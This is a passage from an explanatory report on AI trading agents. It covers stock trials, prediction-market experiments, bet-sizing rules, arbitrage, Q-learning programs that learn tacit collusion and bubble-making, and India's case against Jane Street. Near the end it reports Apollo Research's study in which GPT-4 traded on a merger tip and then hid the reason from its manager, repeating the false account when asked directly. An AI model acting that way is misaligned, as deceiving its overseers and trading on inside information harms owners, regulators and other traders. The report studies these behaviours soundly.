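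Longer tests on past prices can include many more runs, as long as the models don't already know what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times in total on 56 large US companies, using prices from 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. Some runs hid company names and dates to make it harder for models to recognise the period. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

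Wang split each return into the part explained by exposure to the market and to common investment styles, and the remainder, called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. When the names were hidden, no model averaged a return above 8.1% in the 2026 period, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen companies from the same industries.

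The agents tended to buy companies with good news, but the news did not help them. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about other companies. This is compatible with Lopez-Lira and Tang's findings because their strategy traded every day in thousands of companies and did best with small ones. Wang's agents made decisions only once every five trading days and chose among companies that many analysts follow. In the 2026 data, Wang found no measurable price reaction left an hour after a headline appeared.

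### Newer models and private systems

Most of the live trials used models from 2025. The Hong Kong trial included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Wang tested small and mid-sized models as recent as Claude Haiku 5.5. None of these trials used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they can't show what those models would earn.

It is unclear how much a stronger model would help. In LiveTradeBench, a model's general ability had almost no correlation with its return on shares (0.05). More capable agents did earn more in Galanis's experiments, where each agent had private information and good reasoning could reveal what the others knew. The agents in the live trials, however, mostly had the same prices and news as everyone else. A stronger model might gain more from finding information that others have overlooked than from interpreting the same headlines.

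Public trials also can't show what private systems earn at professional firms. A firm can give an agent data that others don't have, trade at much lower cost, test hundreds of strategies and use only those that work. If one of its agents had a lasting edge, the firm would have reason to keep it secret, because imitators would reduce the profit. The public record may therefore underrepresent successful agents.

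The market maker Optiver reports in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* that the latest models can price simple scenarios, reason through rules and outline basic strategies. One of its traders therefore gave language models the exam that its interns take and a mock assessment designed for traders with six months' experience. Even a model that passed both might not trade at a profit. The revenue figures that Jane Street and its rivals publish cover whole firms, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if any, AI agents earned.

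## Forecasting agents in prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on rain in Miami costs 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of rain at about 30%. Two of the largest prediction markets are Kalshi, which the US futures regulator oversees, and Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain.

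Prediction contracts test informational advantage more directly than shares do. A share has no date on which everyone learns its true value, and its price may rise just because the whole market is rising. A prediction contract settles at $1 or zero. Each trader's gain is another's loss, so traders as a group break even before fees and lose money after them. An agent can make money consistently only by being right where the price is wrong. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that paying 99 cents for a contract that then pays $1 reveals almost nothing about the buyer, but a trader who keeps winning with 20-cent contracts has probably understood something the market missed.

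Skill can also show up quickly when an agent's edge is large. If an agent repeatedly pays 50 cents for contracts worth 60 cents, its average profit should be two standard errors above zero after about 100 unrelated bets. With an edge of only two cents, it needs about 2,500 bets to reach the same level.

### Six models on Kalshi and Polymarket

From 12 January to 9 March 2026, Zhang and colleagues let six language models trade on Kalshi with $10,000 of real money each. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions and recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and trade without anyone's approval. The software stopped it from borrowing, moving money out, or putting more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

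| Model | Return on Kalshi (57 days) | Settled Kalshi positions that won | Return on Polymarket (28 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | No trades |

The average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%, partly because the models traded less there. One never traded, and the others made between 18 and 155 trades each. The Polymarket trial was also half as long, but that explains only some of the difference, since the Kalshi accounts lost an average of about 12% of their remaining money in the last 23 days. The models could search all of Polymarket for opportunities, but on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts that the researchers had selected.

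The Kalshi trial was mostly a test of weather forecasting, since bets on temperatures, snowfall and other weather made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Grok 4.20 did best on these bets. After 17 days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets, its account reached $11,555 on 6 February. Five days later, the account lost 9% in a little over five hours when several related positions settled against it together, a kind of loss that a limit on each market does not prevent.

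Trading costs also reduced returns, as bid-ask spreads were often two to five cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can sell at only 48 loses 4%, so an agent with no edge would lose a quarter of its money after turning over its account about seven times. The models closed more than half of their positions before settlement, and most models lost money on these early exits. Models that did more research did not earn more.

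### When an accurate forecast makes money

Even an agent that forecasts better than the market can lose money by betting badly. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) works out how an agent should bet if it is more accurate than the market but doesn't know the true probabilities.

For a yes-or-no contract, write *q* for the price, *p* for the agent's forecast and *t* for the true probability. The simplest version of their rule is to buy 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or any fixed multiple of that number. If the forecast is below the price, the agent bets against the event instead. Its expected profit is

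[(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *q*)² − *L*.

The part in square brackets is the accuracy gap, which is positive when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. The next term measures how much the agent disagrees with the market, and *L* is the liquidity cost from the agent's price impact.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the agent forecasts 90% and the true probability is 60%. The agent is much less accurate than the market, so its accuracy gap is −0.08. Adding the 0.16 from its disagreement with the market gives an expected profit of eight cents on 0.8 contracts, before liquidity costs. The agent can expect a profit because it is right that the contract is underpriced, even though it greatly overestimates by how much.

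Disagreeing with the price is not enough to make a profit, however. If the price is exactly right, any disagreement lowers the agent's accuracy by an amount equal to the disagreement term, so the two terms cancel and expected profit is zero. With an automated market maker, as in Galanis's experiments, an agent that moves the price to its own forecast pays a liquidity cost equal to the disagreement term, so its expected profit equals the accuracy gap.

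Betting becomes harder when an event has three or more possible outcomes, because a forecast can be better than the market's overall and still be badly wrong about one of them. Gu and colleagues give an example in which Kelly sizing fails. With three outcomes, the Kelly rule divides the agent's money among them in proportion to its forecast. For an agent with $100, their example works out as follows:

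| Outcome | Market price | Forecast | True probability | Agent spends | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 10% | $64 | $8 |
| B | 10% | 32% | 10% | $32 | $32 |
| C | 10% | 4% | 80% | $4 | $32 |

The forecast is slightly more accurate than the market, with a total squared error of 0.92 compared with 0.98, but the agent turns $100 into $72 on average. The Kelly rule assumes the forecast is correct, so the agent puts $64 on an outcome that almost never happens. It would have done better to act on its correct judgement that A was overpriced. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, it bets against A and C and in favour of B, each in proportion to its disagreement with the price. It then gains an average of about 14 cents for every 22 cents it spends.

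They also prove that this is essentially the only kind of rule that gives an expected profit to every forecaster who is more accurate than the market, whatever the true probabilities are. The guarantee holds only if the liquidity cost is no larger than the disagreement term. It covers only expected profit, so an agent can still have a long run of losses.

### Newer models and a $200 pilot

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models, covering events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated trades at the actual buying and selling prices but assumed that an agent could buy any amount without moving them. These are the results for five of the best forecasters, in percentage points of the money staked. B and C are different prompts for the same model.

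| Forecaster | From accuracy | From disagreement | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

The top three were more accurate than the market price, by a margin that is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still made a simulated profit, because it tended to be on the right side when it disagreed with the market price. Kelly bet sizing with the same forecasts lost nearly everything in four of the five cases. In the fifth, it made an enormous gain, but its uncertainty range included total loss.

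These returns overstate how well AI forecasters performed as a group, since most of the 18 models lost money in the simulations. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An agent using Gemini 3 then traded on Kalshi in a 26-day live pilot in April and May 2026. It started with $200, filled 236 orders in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. It paid $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, it would have gained 24%.

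The pilot shows that the rule can work with real spreads and fees, and that orders often go unfilled, as about 40% of the agent's did. It can't show much about the agent's skill. The Sharpe ratio was 3.35, but over 26 days it would have to be about 7.5 to pass the usual test of two standard errors. Gu and colleagues' 90% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 6.1. About nine-tenths of the profit came from the accuracy term, which luck affects because it depends on how the events turn out. The average order was for only 11 contracts, so the pilot also doesn't show what would happen with $200,000. Gu and colleagues state that they did not set out to prove a reliable trading advantage.

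### Why the studies disagree

Better models partly explain this. The six models in *Prediction Arena* had been released, or were close to release, by the start of 2026, and the three most accurate forecasters in Gu and colleagues' table are newer.

Bet sizing matters too, judging by the models that appear in both studies. Gemini 3 lost 30.5% in *Prediction Arena*, where it chose its own trades, but made 14.2% in Gu and colleagues' simulation, where a formula set the size of each bet. GPT-5.2 lost 4.4% and Grok 4.1 lost 9.1% in the simulation, while versions of these models lost 20.5% and 30.8% in *Prediction Arena*.

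However, those percentages aren't directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues divide profit by the total amount staked, while Zhang and colleagues divide it by the starting balance. An agent that loses 4.4% of what it stakes and turns over its account five times loses about 20% of its starting balance. GPT-5.2 may therefore have performed about equally badly in both studies.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, isolated the effect of selection and bet sizing by applying five betting rules to one archive of forecasts from their own Polymarket agent:

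| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 only where the edge exceeds five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass checks on confidence, liquidity and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

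The worst of these rules is close to the one that Gu and colleagues recommend, but their guarantee requires forecasts that are better than the market's. These forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.329 on the events that had settled, worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by answering 50% to every question. When forecasts are bad, the largest disagreements with the market are often the largest mistakes, so betting most on them is ruinous. The profitable rule made only $131 on 42 trades, which could easily be luck. The live agent had made $53.92 from 20 predictions.

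*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models in a market that is much harder to beat, football betting. The models had to forecast all 104 matches a day in advance and bet up to $100 of imaginary money on each.

| Forecaster | Squared error (lower is better) | Return on stakes | Profit or loss | Bets against the favourite |
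|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.471 | +10.3% | +$650 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | +8.0% | +$118 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | +3.7% | +$322 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | −18.1% | −$275 | 58% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.469 | – | – | – |

No model was more accurate than the odds. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmakers'. Three of them made money, but favourites won more often than the odds implied during this tournament, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041. Claude cited the betting odds in every forecast but usually bet against the favourite. Grok gained 33% on its bets against the favourite, but it made only five of them. With 104 matches, luck alone could easily change a return by eight percentage points either way.

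Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest simulated return in Gu and colleagues' study but the least accurate forecasts in this one. The difference may be due to the markets. Bookmakers and professional gamblers study World Cup matches intensively, while Kalshi and Polymarket list thousands of questions that few people examine closely.

Evidence from the 2024 US election fits this explanation. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested whether a trader could have profited on Kalshi by following well-known poll-based forecasting models. In the national presidential race, the trader would have lost at least 92 cents of every dollar. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, a trader who followed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have made 58 cents per dollar. Trading in all 24 House markets totaled only $236,000, compared with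 $168 million in the two main presidential contracts. The presidential result depends on a single outcome, and the House markets were open for only six days before the election, so neither result is a reliable estimate of long-run returns. But we would expect this pattern if forecasters have the largest edge in markets where there is the least money to win.

### Who makes the money

Crane and Strumpf also had Kalshi's records of every trade in its election markets between 4 October and 5 November 2024. A small number of extremely active users dominated the trading:

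| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit or loss per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Users in the last group each made at least 150 trades a day, which almost certainly requires software. They can make a small profit per dollar on a very high volume, much as market makers do. An AI agent would have to compete with them for the money that casual users lose.

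The table exaggerates the difference in skill, because the result of one election affected nearly all of these bets. One-trade users put 73% of the money they bet on the presidential race on Kamala Harris, while the most active group put 64% on Donald Trump. If Harris had won, the one-trade users would have looked much more skilled.

Profits on Polymarket are similarly concentrated. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined 1.54 million wallets that traded there in 2026 up to 17 October. About 69% lost money, and the top 1% made 89% of all profits. Past success only weakly predicted future success. Among 1,101 wallets with good records, those that made a profit one week were more likely to do so the next, but most of this pattern disappeared when Jia and Sun left out weeks with no profit or loss.

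Anyone can see these wallets' trades on the blockchain, so an agent could try to copy the winners. Jia and Sun built a system that did this. It made 20 purchases of about $1 each with real money and lost $3.04. It usually paid about a cent per contract more than the wallet it was copying, because the original purchase had used up the cheapest offers or the price had since moved. A larger simulated account made $44.18, but one trade earned $56.07, so the others lost money overall.

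### Profit without forecasting

An agent can also profit through arbitrage when prices are inconsistent with one another, without forecasting the outcome. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 22 cents. Buying all three costs 97 cents and pays $1 whoever wins.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. The most successful account made $2.01 million in 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 per transaction. The top ten accounts together made $8.2 million. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, but Jia and Sun's copying system paid as much as four cents in fees on a $1 trade in October 2026.

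A language model could help find contradictions between markets that word their questions differently. One market may ask who will win the presidency, while another asks which party will win both the presidency and Congress. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for such links and found 13 pairs of related markets for the 2024 election. Traders had made only about $95,000 from these pairs.

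*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used a much stricter definition of arbitrage and found far less of it. Saguillo and colleagues had counted trades that one account made within about an hour of each other, but a trader who buys two contracts half an hour apart may have taken a risk that paid off. They also counted differences between a question's "yes" and "no" prices. Gebele and colleagues excluded these because both prices come from the same order book, and a check of 308 million messages found only 20 mismatches, all apparently errors in the data feed.

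The study counted arbitrage only when a trader completed the whole set of contracts quickly. Most of this arbitrage used a Polymarket tool that converts some combinations of contracts into cash before the event is settled. Suppose there are three candidates, and a trader bets against A and B at a total cost of $1.15. This pays $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C does, which is the same as $1 in cash plus a contract on C. The tool makes this exchange immediately. If the contract on C then sells for 18 cents, the trader has made three cents and can use the money again within seconds.

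By this measure, arbitrage profits were $291,424 in the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied and $1.12 million over the site's whole history up to early 2026. The typical profit from a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to eight cents in early 2026, as one would expect when more traders compete for the same opportunities. Some price contradictions still lasted longer than 50 minutes, but nearly all were of a kind the tool cannot convert, so a trader must lock up money until the event is settled to profit from them.

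### Suspected insiders

Some of the most profitable bets on Polymarket probably involved no forecasting. In August 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, reported that it had identified 566 suspicious wallets. According to *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026), the group looked for successful bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes that the market rated at 35% or less. Typically, someone had opened a new account, placed one such bet, withdrawn the winnings and disappeared. The 152 wallets that bet on military events won an average of 97.2% of their bets and a total of $8 million, or about $53,000 each.

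Forecasting skill alone rarely produces such a record. An excellent forecaster who buys a contract at 35 cents, correctly putting the chance at 45%, will still lose most of the time and expects to make 29 cents per dollar. Someone who knows that the attack will take place tonight always wins, and makes $1.86 per dollar on the same contract. An insider can therefore build a near-perfect record in very few bets, while a forecaster's edge is a slightly better average over hundreds.

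A high win rate is not proof. If 1,000 strangers each open an account and bet on a 35% chance, about 350 will win, and some of them will withdraw the money and never return. A search for new accounts that won and left would also find these people. Still, authorities have arrested people in some of the cases that came to light in 2026.

An AI agent that reads only public sources knows less than an insider and may lose money to one. If a contract on an air strike trades at 10 cents and the agent concludes from the news that this is about right, it may offer to sell at 11 cents to somebody who knows the date of the strike. The agent could instead watch for suspicious bets and copy them, as other traders already do. Hours before the US began bombing Iran, someone used a suspicious wallet to bet that it would, and two other traders copied the bet with $200,000 and $100,000.

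### How much an agent could earn

A small account could grow quickly if the simulated returns held up. An agent that staked a tenth of its money each week and made 30% on what it staked would grow its account by 3% a week, turning $10,000 into about $1 million in three years.

It would run out of suitable markets before then. An agent's profit is roughly the amount of money traded in a market, multiplied by the agent's share of that trading and by its profit per dollar. The 2024 election markets give some idea of the scale. The shares in the table below are assumptions. The House profit rate is about half of what someone following FiveThirtyEight would have made in those races, and the Senate rate is the full amount they would have made. The rate in the last two rows is what Kalshi's most active users earned.

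| Market | Money traded | Agent's share | Profit per dollar | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 House races on Kalshi | $236,000 | 5% | 30% | $3,540 |
| 19 Senate races on Kalshi | $10.1 million | 1% | 5% | $5,050 |
| All Kalshi election markets | $338 million | 1% | 1.5% | $50,700 |
| Polymarket's presidential market | $3.6 billion | 1% | 1.5% | $540,000 |

The House races would have been the best place for a good forecaster, but each had only about $10,000 of trading. At these rates, an agent would make about $150 per race. It could repeat this in a thousand obscure markets at little extra cost, and would make about $150,000 if it had an edge in all of them.

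An agent that did 10% of the trading in the large markets, instead of 1%, would make about $500,000 on Kalshi's elections and $5.4 million on Polymarket's presidential market. It would be one of the dominant traders, like the Polymarket account that made $2 million from arbitrage. For it to make $1 billion a year with the same share and the same profit per dollar, total trading in its markets would have to be about $670 billion, 185 times as much as Polymarket's presidential market had in 2024.

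Prediction markets have grown since then. Saguillo and colleagues describe tens of thousands of active Polymarket users during the 2024 election, while Jia and Sun counted more than 1.5 million wallets in 2026, although one person can have several. Larger markets would raise the limit on what an agent could earn but would also give professional trading firms more reason to compete for the same profits.

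## Collusion, manipulation and inside information

Traders with the same information compete away some of their profit, and each would earn more if they all traded less. In simulations, trading programs can learn to do this without communicating with each other. Other programs have learned to push an asset's price past its true value and profit from the reversal. An agent might also trade on inside information and hide that it did so.

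### What traders gain by holding back

Suppose two informed traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $52, and the price rises by one cent for every 100 shares they buy. If each maximises its own profit, they buy 6,667 shares apiece. A cartel would limit them to 5,000 each.

| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 6,667 | $51.33 | $4,444 |
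| Perfect cartel | 5,000 | $51.00 | $5,000 |
| One trader cheats on the cartel | 7,500 and 5,000 | $51.25 | $5,625 and $3,750 |

A trader that cheats gains an extra $625 in that round. If the other trader responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater loses $556 in each, so cheating loses money overall. This threat deters cheating only if the other trader can tell from the price that somebody bought too much.

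A perfect cartel of two traders earns only an eighth more than the two would earn by competing. A cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times as much as nine competing traders, but it would have more members who might cheat.

### Programs that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether programs could reach such an outcome without communicating. Its simulated market extends Kyle's model. In each round, two informed programs trade a new asset, such as an option that is about to expire, and both know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders place random orders. Other investors ignore news and buy more whenever the price falls below the asset's usual value. The market maker uses data from the last 10,000 rounds to try to keep its own holdings small and its prices accurate.

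The informed programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores for every order it could place in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. With ten possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updates the score of the order it has just placed:

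new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation).

The last term raises the score of orders that lead to profitable situations later. The programs choose most of their orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest score. They have no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices.

With little noise trading, the programs' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10% above the competitive level. In the example with the $52 share, each trader would make about $4,860.

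The programs sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. They normally traded cautiously, but if the price moved unusually far towards the asset's true value, both traded aggressively in the next round. To confirm this, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order than usual. That program made more money in that round at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

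The researchers also added noise orders that moved the price against the programs. When these orders were 0.25% as large as a program's typical order, the programs did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount at each size, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after that. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

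This strategy fails when noise trading is heavy, because the price no longer reveals whether a rival has traded aggressively. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, because they learned to avoid aggressive trading even when it would be profitable. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy heavily. It pays too much, loses money and gives large orders a low score. It then rarely tries them again, so the score stays too low. If it has good luck instead, it keeps placing large orders until their score falls to a realistic level. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in this market, the other did not respond.

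Dou and his co-authors call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both raised profits by roughly the same amount, but the money came from different people. The competitive and cartel profits in the table below come from the model's formulas, and all amounts are averages per round in the model's units.

| Market | Competitive profit | Profit of each program | Cartel profit | Who lost money |
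|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise trading | 49 | 54 | 55 | Investors who ignore news (108) |
| Heavy noise trading | 49 | 54 | 55 | Investors who ignore news (88), noise traders (20) |
| Few investors who ignore news | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | Noise traders (1.08) |

In the last of these markets, the programs learned to avoid aggressive trading however much noise there was. With few investors to trade against the informed programs, even traders who aren't colluding must trade cautiously to keep their information from showing in the price. Traders can therefore infer too little from the price about any one trader's behaviour to support a trigger strategy.

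Collusion made prices less accurate in both cases. In the example with the $52 share, competition leaves the price 67 cents too low, while traders who got three-quarters of the way to a cartel would leave it 83 cents too low. The market also became less liquid, meaning that random orders left the market maker with larger unwanted holdings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out that the price-trigger strategy is paradoxical, because it works only when prices are informative but makes them less so.

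Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The researchers instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by trading differently. Brown's objection is stronger for the programs that learned to avoid large orders, since they neither monitor nor punish each other. However, the investors on the other side of the trades lose about as much to these programs as to those that do.

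### Programs that create bubbles

The Q-learning programs profit from information by using it cautiously. In a second project, the same researchers gave programs a planning module to anticipate how an order now will affect prices later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error.

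Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from $50 to $52. Informed traders in Kyle's model stop buying before the price reaches $52. The planning programs keep buying together until the price is above $52, which attracts trend followers, and then sell to them at, say, $54. After bad news, they can do the reverse and push the price too low.

This is harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Once the price is far above $52, each program has a reason to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, there is little profit to take away from a program that failed to cooperate. The programs still learned a more elaborate set of price triggers that kept them buying and selling together. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market much more fragile.

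An agent could therefore help push a price away from the asset's value and profit from knowing that the price is wrong. Its gain would depend on how many trend followers it could attract and how much it knew about the asset's value.

### From simulations to real markets

People may behave differently in a laboratory experiment than they would outside it. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, because they do not distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is reasonable if a firm uses the same program in a market like the simulated one, but real markets differ from the simulation in important ways, and real agents may not be Q-learners.

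The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during US trading hours, this would take between three and 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds per second, it would take between one day and eight and a half years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Firms can shorten the process by training programs in simulations before they trade with real money. However, if two firms train their programs separately against simulated rivals, the programs might not respond to each other in the way a price-trigger strategy requires.

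In tests with two to nine informed programs, the programs captured less of the possible gain from collusion as their number rose, although with light noise trading this decline began only with four programs. All of the programs also knew the asset's exact value. Real traders have different estimates, so a trader that sees a large price move may be unable to tell whether a rival stopped colluding or received better information.

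No new trader could enter the simulated market to exploit the programs' restraint. In the example with the $52 share, suppose a third informed trader arrives while the first two are buying 5,000 shares each. The newcomer's best response is also to buy 5,000, which raises the price to $51.50 and cuts each original trader's profit from $5,000 to $2,500, the same amount the newcomer makes. The newcomer needs the same information to do this, so a cartel would be safest if few others could obtain it.

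Newcomers could be people as well as programs. In slides for a central banking conference, Goldstein (2026) reports that initial theoretical work suggests people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases. People may have information sources that AI traders lack.

A better algorithm could also break up the collusion that comes from avoiding large orders, because nobody would punish a program that started placing them. According to the 2024 version of the paper, rivals would then upgrade too, until hardly anyone made a profit. In a further simulation, programs that could choose how carefully they learned often settled for a less advanced setting. This is plausible for a fixed group of programs that keep meeting each other, but a newcomer that currently earns nothing would have no profits to protect by holding back.

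Language-model agents may behave differently from Q-learners. Their training data includes accounts of cartels and price wars, so they might recognise the advantage of restraint without millions of rounds of practice. They can also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which weakens Goldstein's argument. Researchers put both kinds of agent in a simulated investment fund, where each investor had to decide whether to withdraw its money before others did. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too often when the fund might default. The language models understood the situation better, but their differing beliefs about it made coordination harder.

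There is little evidence so far that language-model agents restrain their trading. The memecoin agents in DX Terminal Pro crowded into the same tokens, whereas a cartel would have held back. In Galanis's prediction markets, agents usually failed when they had to infer what others knew from several earlier prices, and a price-trigger strategy depends on a similar kind of inference.

High-frequency trading is probably the closest real counterpart to the simulated market. A few firms trade the same contracts against each other thousands of times a day, and newcomers struggle to match them. If collusion without communication occurs there, it would help firms that are already large. A new agent with $10,000 would have too little effect on prices to join such a cartel or threaten it.

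### India's case against Jane Street

Price impact normally costs a trader money, but it can be profitable if the trader also has a larger bet on the price's next move. Suppose a trader buys enough shares to push an index from 100 to 101. It then places a bet that gains $10 million for every point the index falls, and sells the shares, which brings the index back to 100. The trader might lose $1 million on the shares but would gain $10 million on the bet, without needing to know anything about what the shares were worth.

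India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused Jane Street of something similar in July 2025. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), SEBI's interim order alleged that the firm had manipulated the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The firm allegedly bought bank shares and futures early in the day, built a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell, and then sold the shares and futures. SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore, or about $570 million. It barred Jane Street from trading in India but lifted the ban after the firm deposited that amount in escrow.

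Jane Street denies manipulating the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026) and has described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage. If option prices imply a higher level for the index than share prices do, a trader can buy the shares, bet against the index through options and profit when the two prices converge. Such arbitrage involves the same kinds of trade as the alleged manipulation, and it makes prices more consistent.

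The relative size of the two positions therefore matters. In a simple arbitrage, they are about equal, so if the index falls, the loss on the shares cancels the gain on the options. A much larger options position is also a bet that the index will fall. That alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a trader may have an honest reason to expect a fall.

Jane Street has appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal and told it that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. It also asked for detailed order records, including the identities of its counterparties. SEBI replied that it had already handed over everything it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities were irrelevant because it did not accuse them of colluding.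 SEBI also called the request a delaying tactic, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026).

On 21 October 2026, the tribunal finished hearing the dispute over documents and reserved its decision. SEBI said its investigation was still under way, so nobody had yet ruled on whether the trades were manipulative.

A trader can move a smaller market without Jane Street's resources. In September 2026, SEBI took action against two related Indian companies that it accused of distorting prices with alternating futures trades and profiting through options. The companies targeted smaller, less liquid shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

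### Inside information

An agent might receive an inside tip from a person, or come across one while reading its owner's email or company documents.

In 2023, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied what a language model would do with an inside tip. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a fictional company. It received messages saying that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and it looked for good trades without success. A colleague then told it about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading.

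GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those runs, it hid the real reason from its manager, typically by attributing the purchase to market trends or its own analysis. It usually repeated the false explanation when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. It used the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure on it or told it not to trade on inside information.

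The experiment showed that a model could do this without instructions to deceive anyone. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rates can't be applied to the agents people use in 2026. An owner checking why a current agent traded should not rely on its own account, because a record of everything it read before placing the order would be better evidence.

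## Blockchain markets and who controls an agent's money

An agent that makes a profit needs somewhere to keep it. Banks and brokers open accounts only for customers they have identified, and an AI agent can't be such a customer. A program can hold money on a public blockchain without anyone approving an account, so an AI with independent resources is easiest to imagine there.

### Accounts and keys

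A bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer. Because the bank keeps the records, it can refuse a payment, reverse a mistaken one, or freeze the balance when a court orders it to. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a control point. Ordinary money generally has to pass through them, so governments require them to identify customers and block dangerous ones. If an agent trades through an ordinary account and harms somebody, the victim can sue a named person, and a court can have the balance seized.

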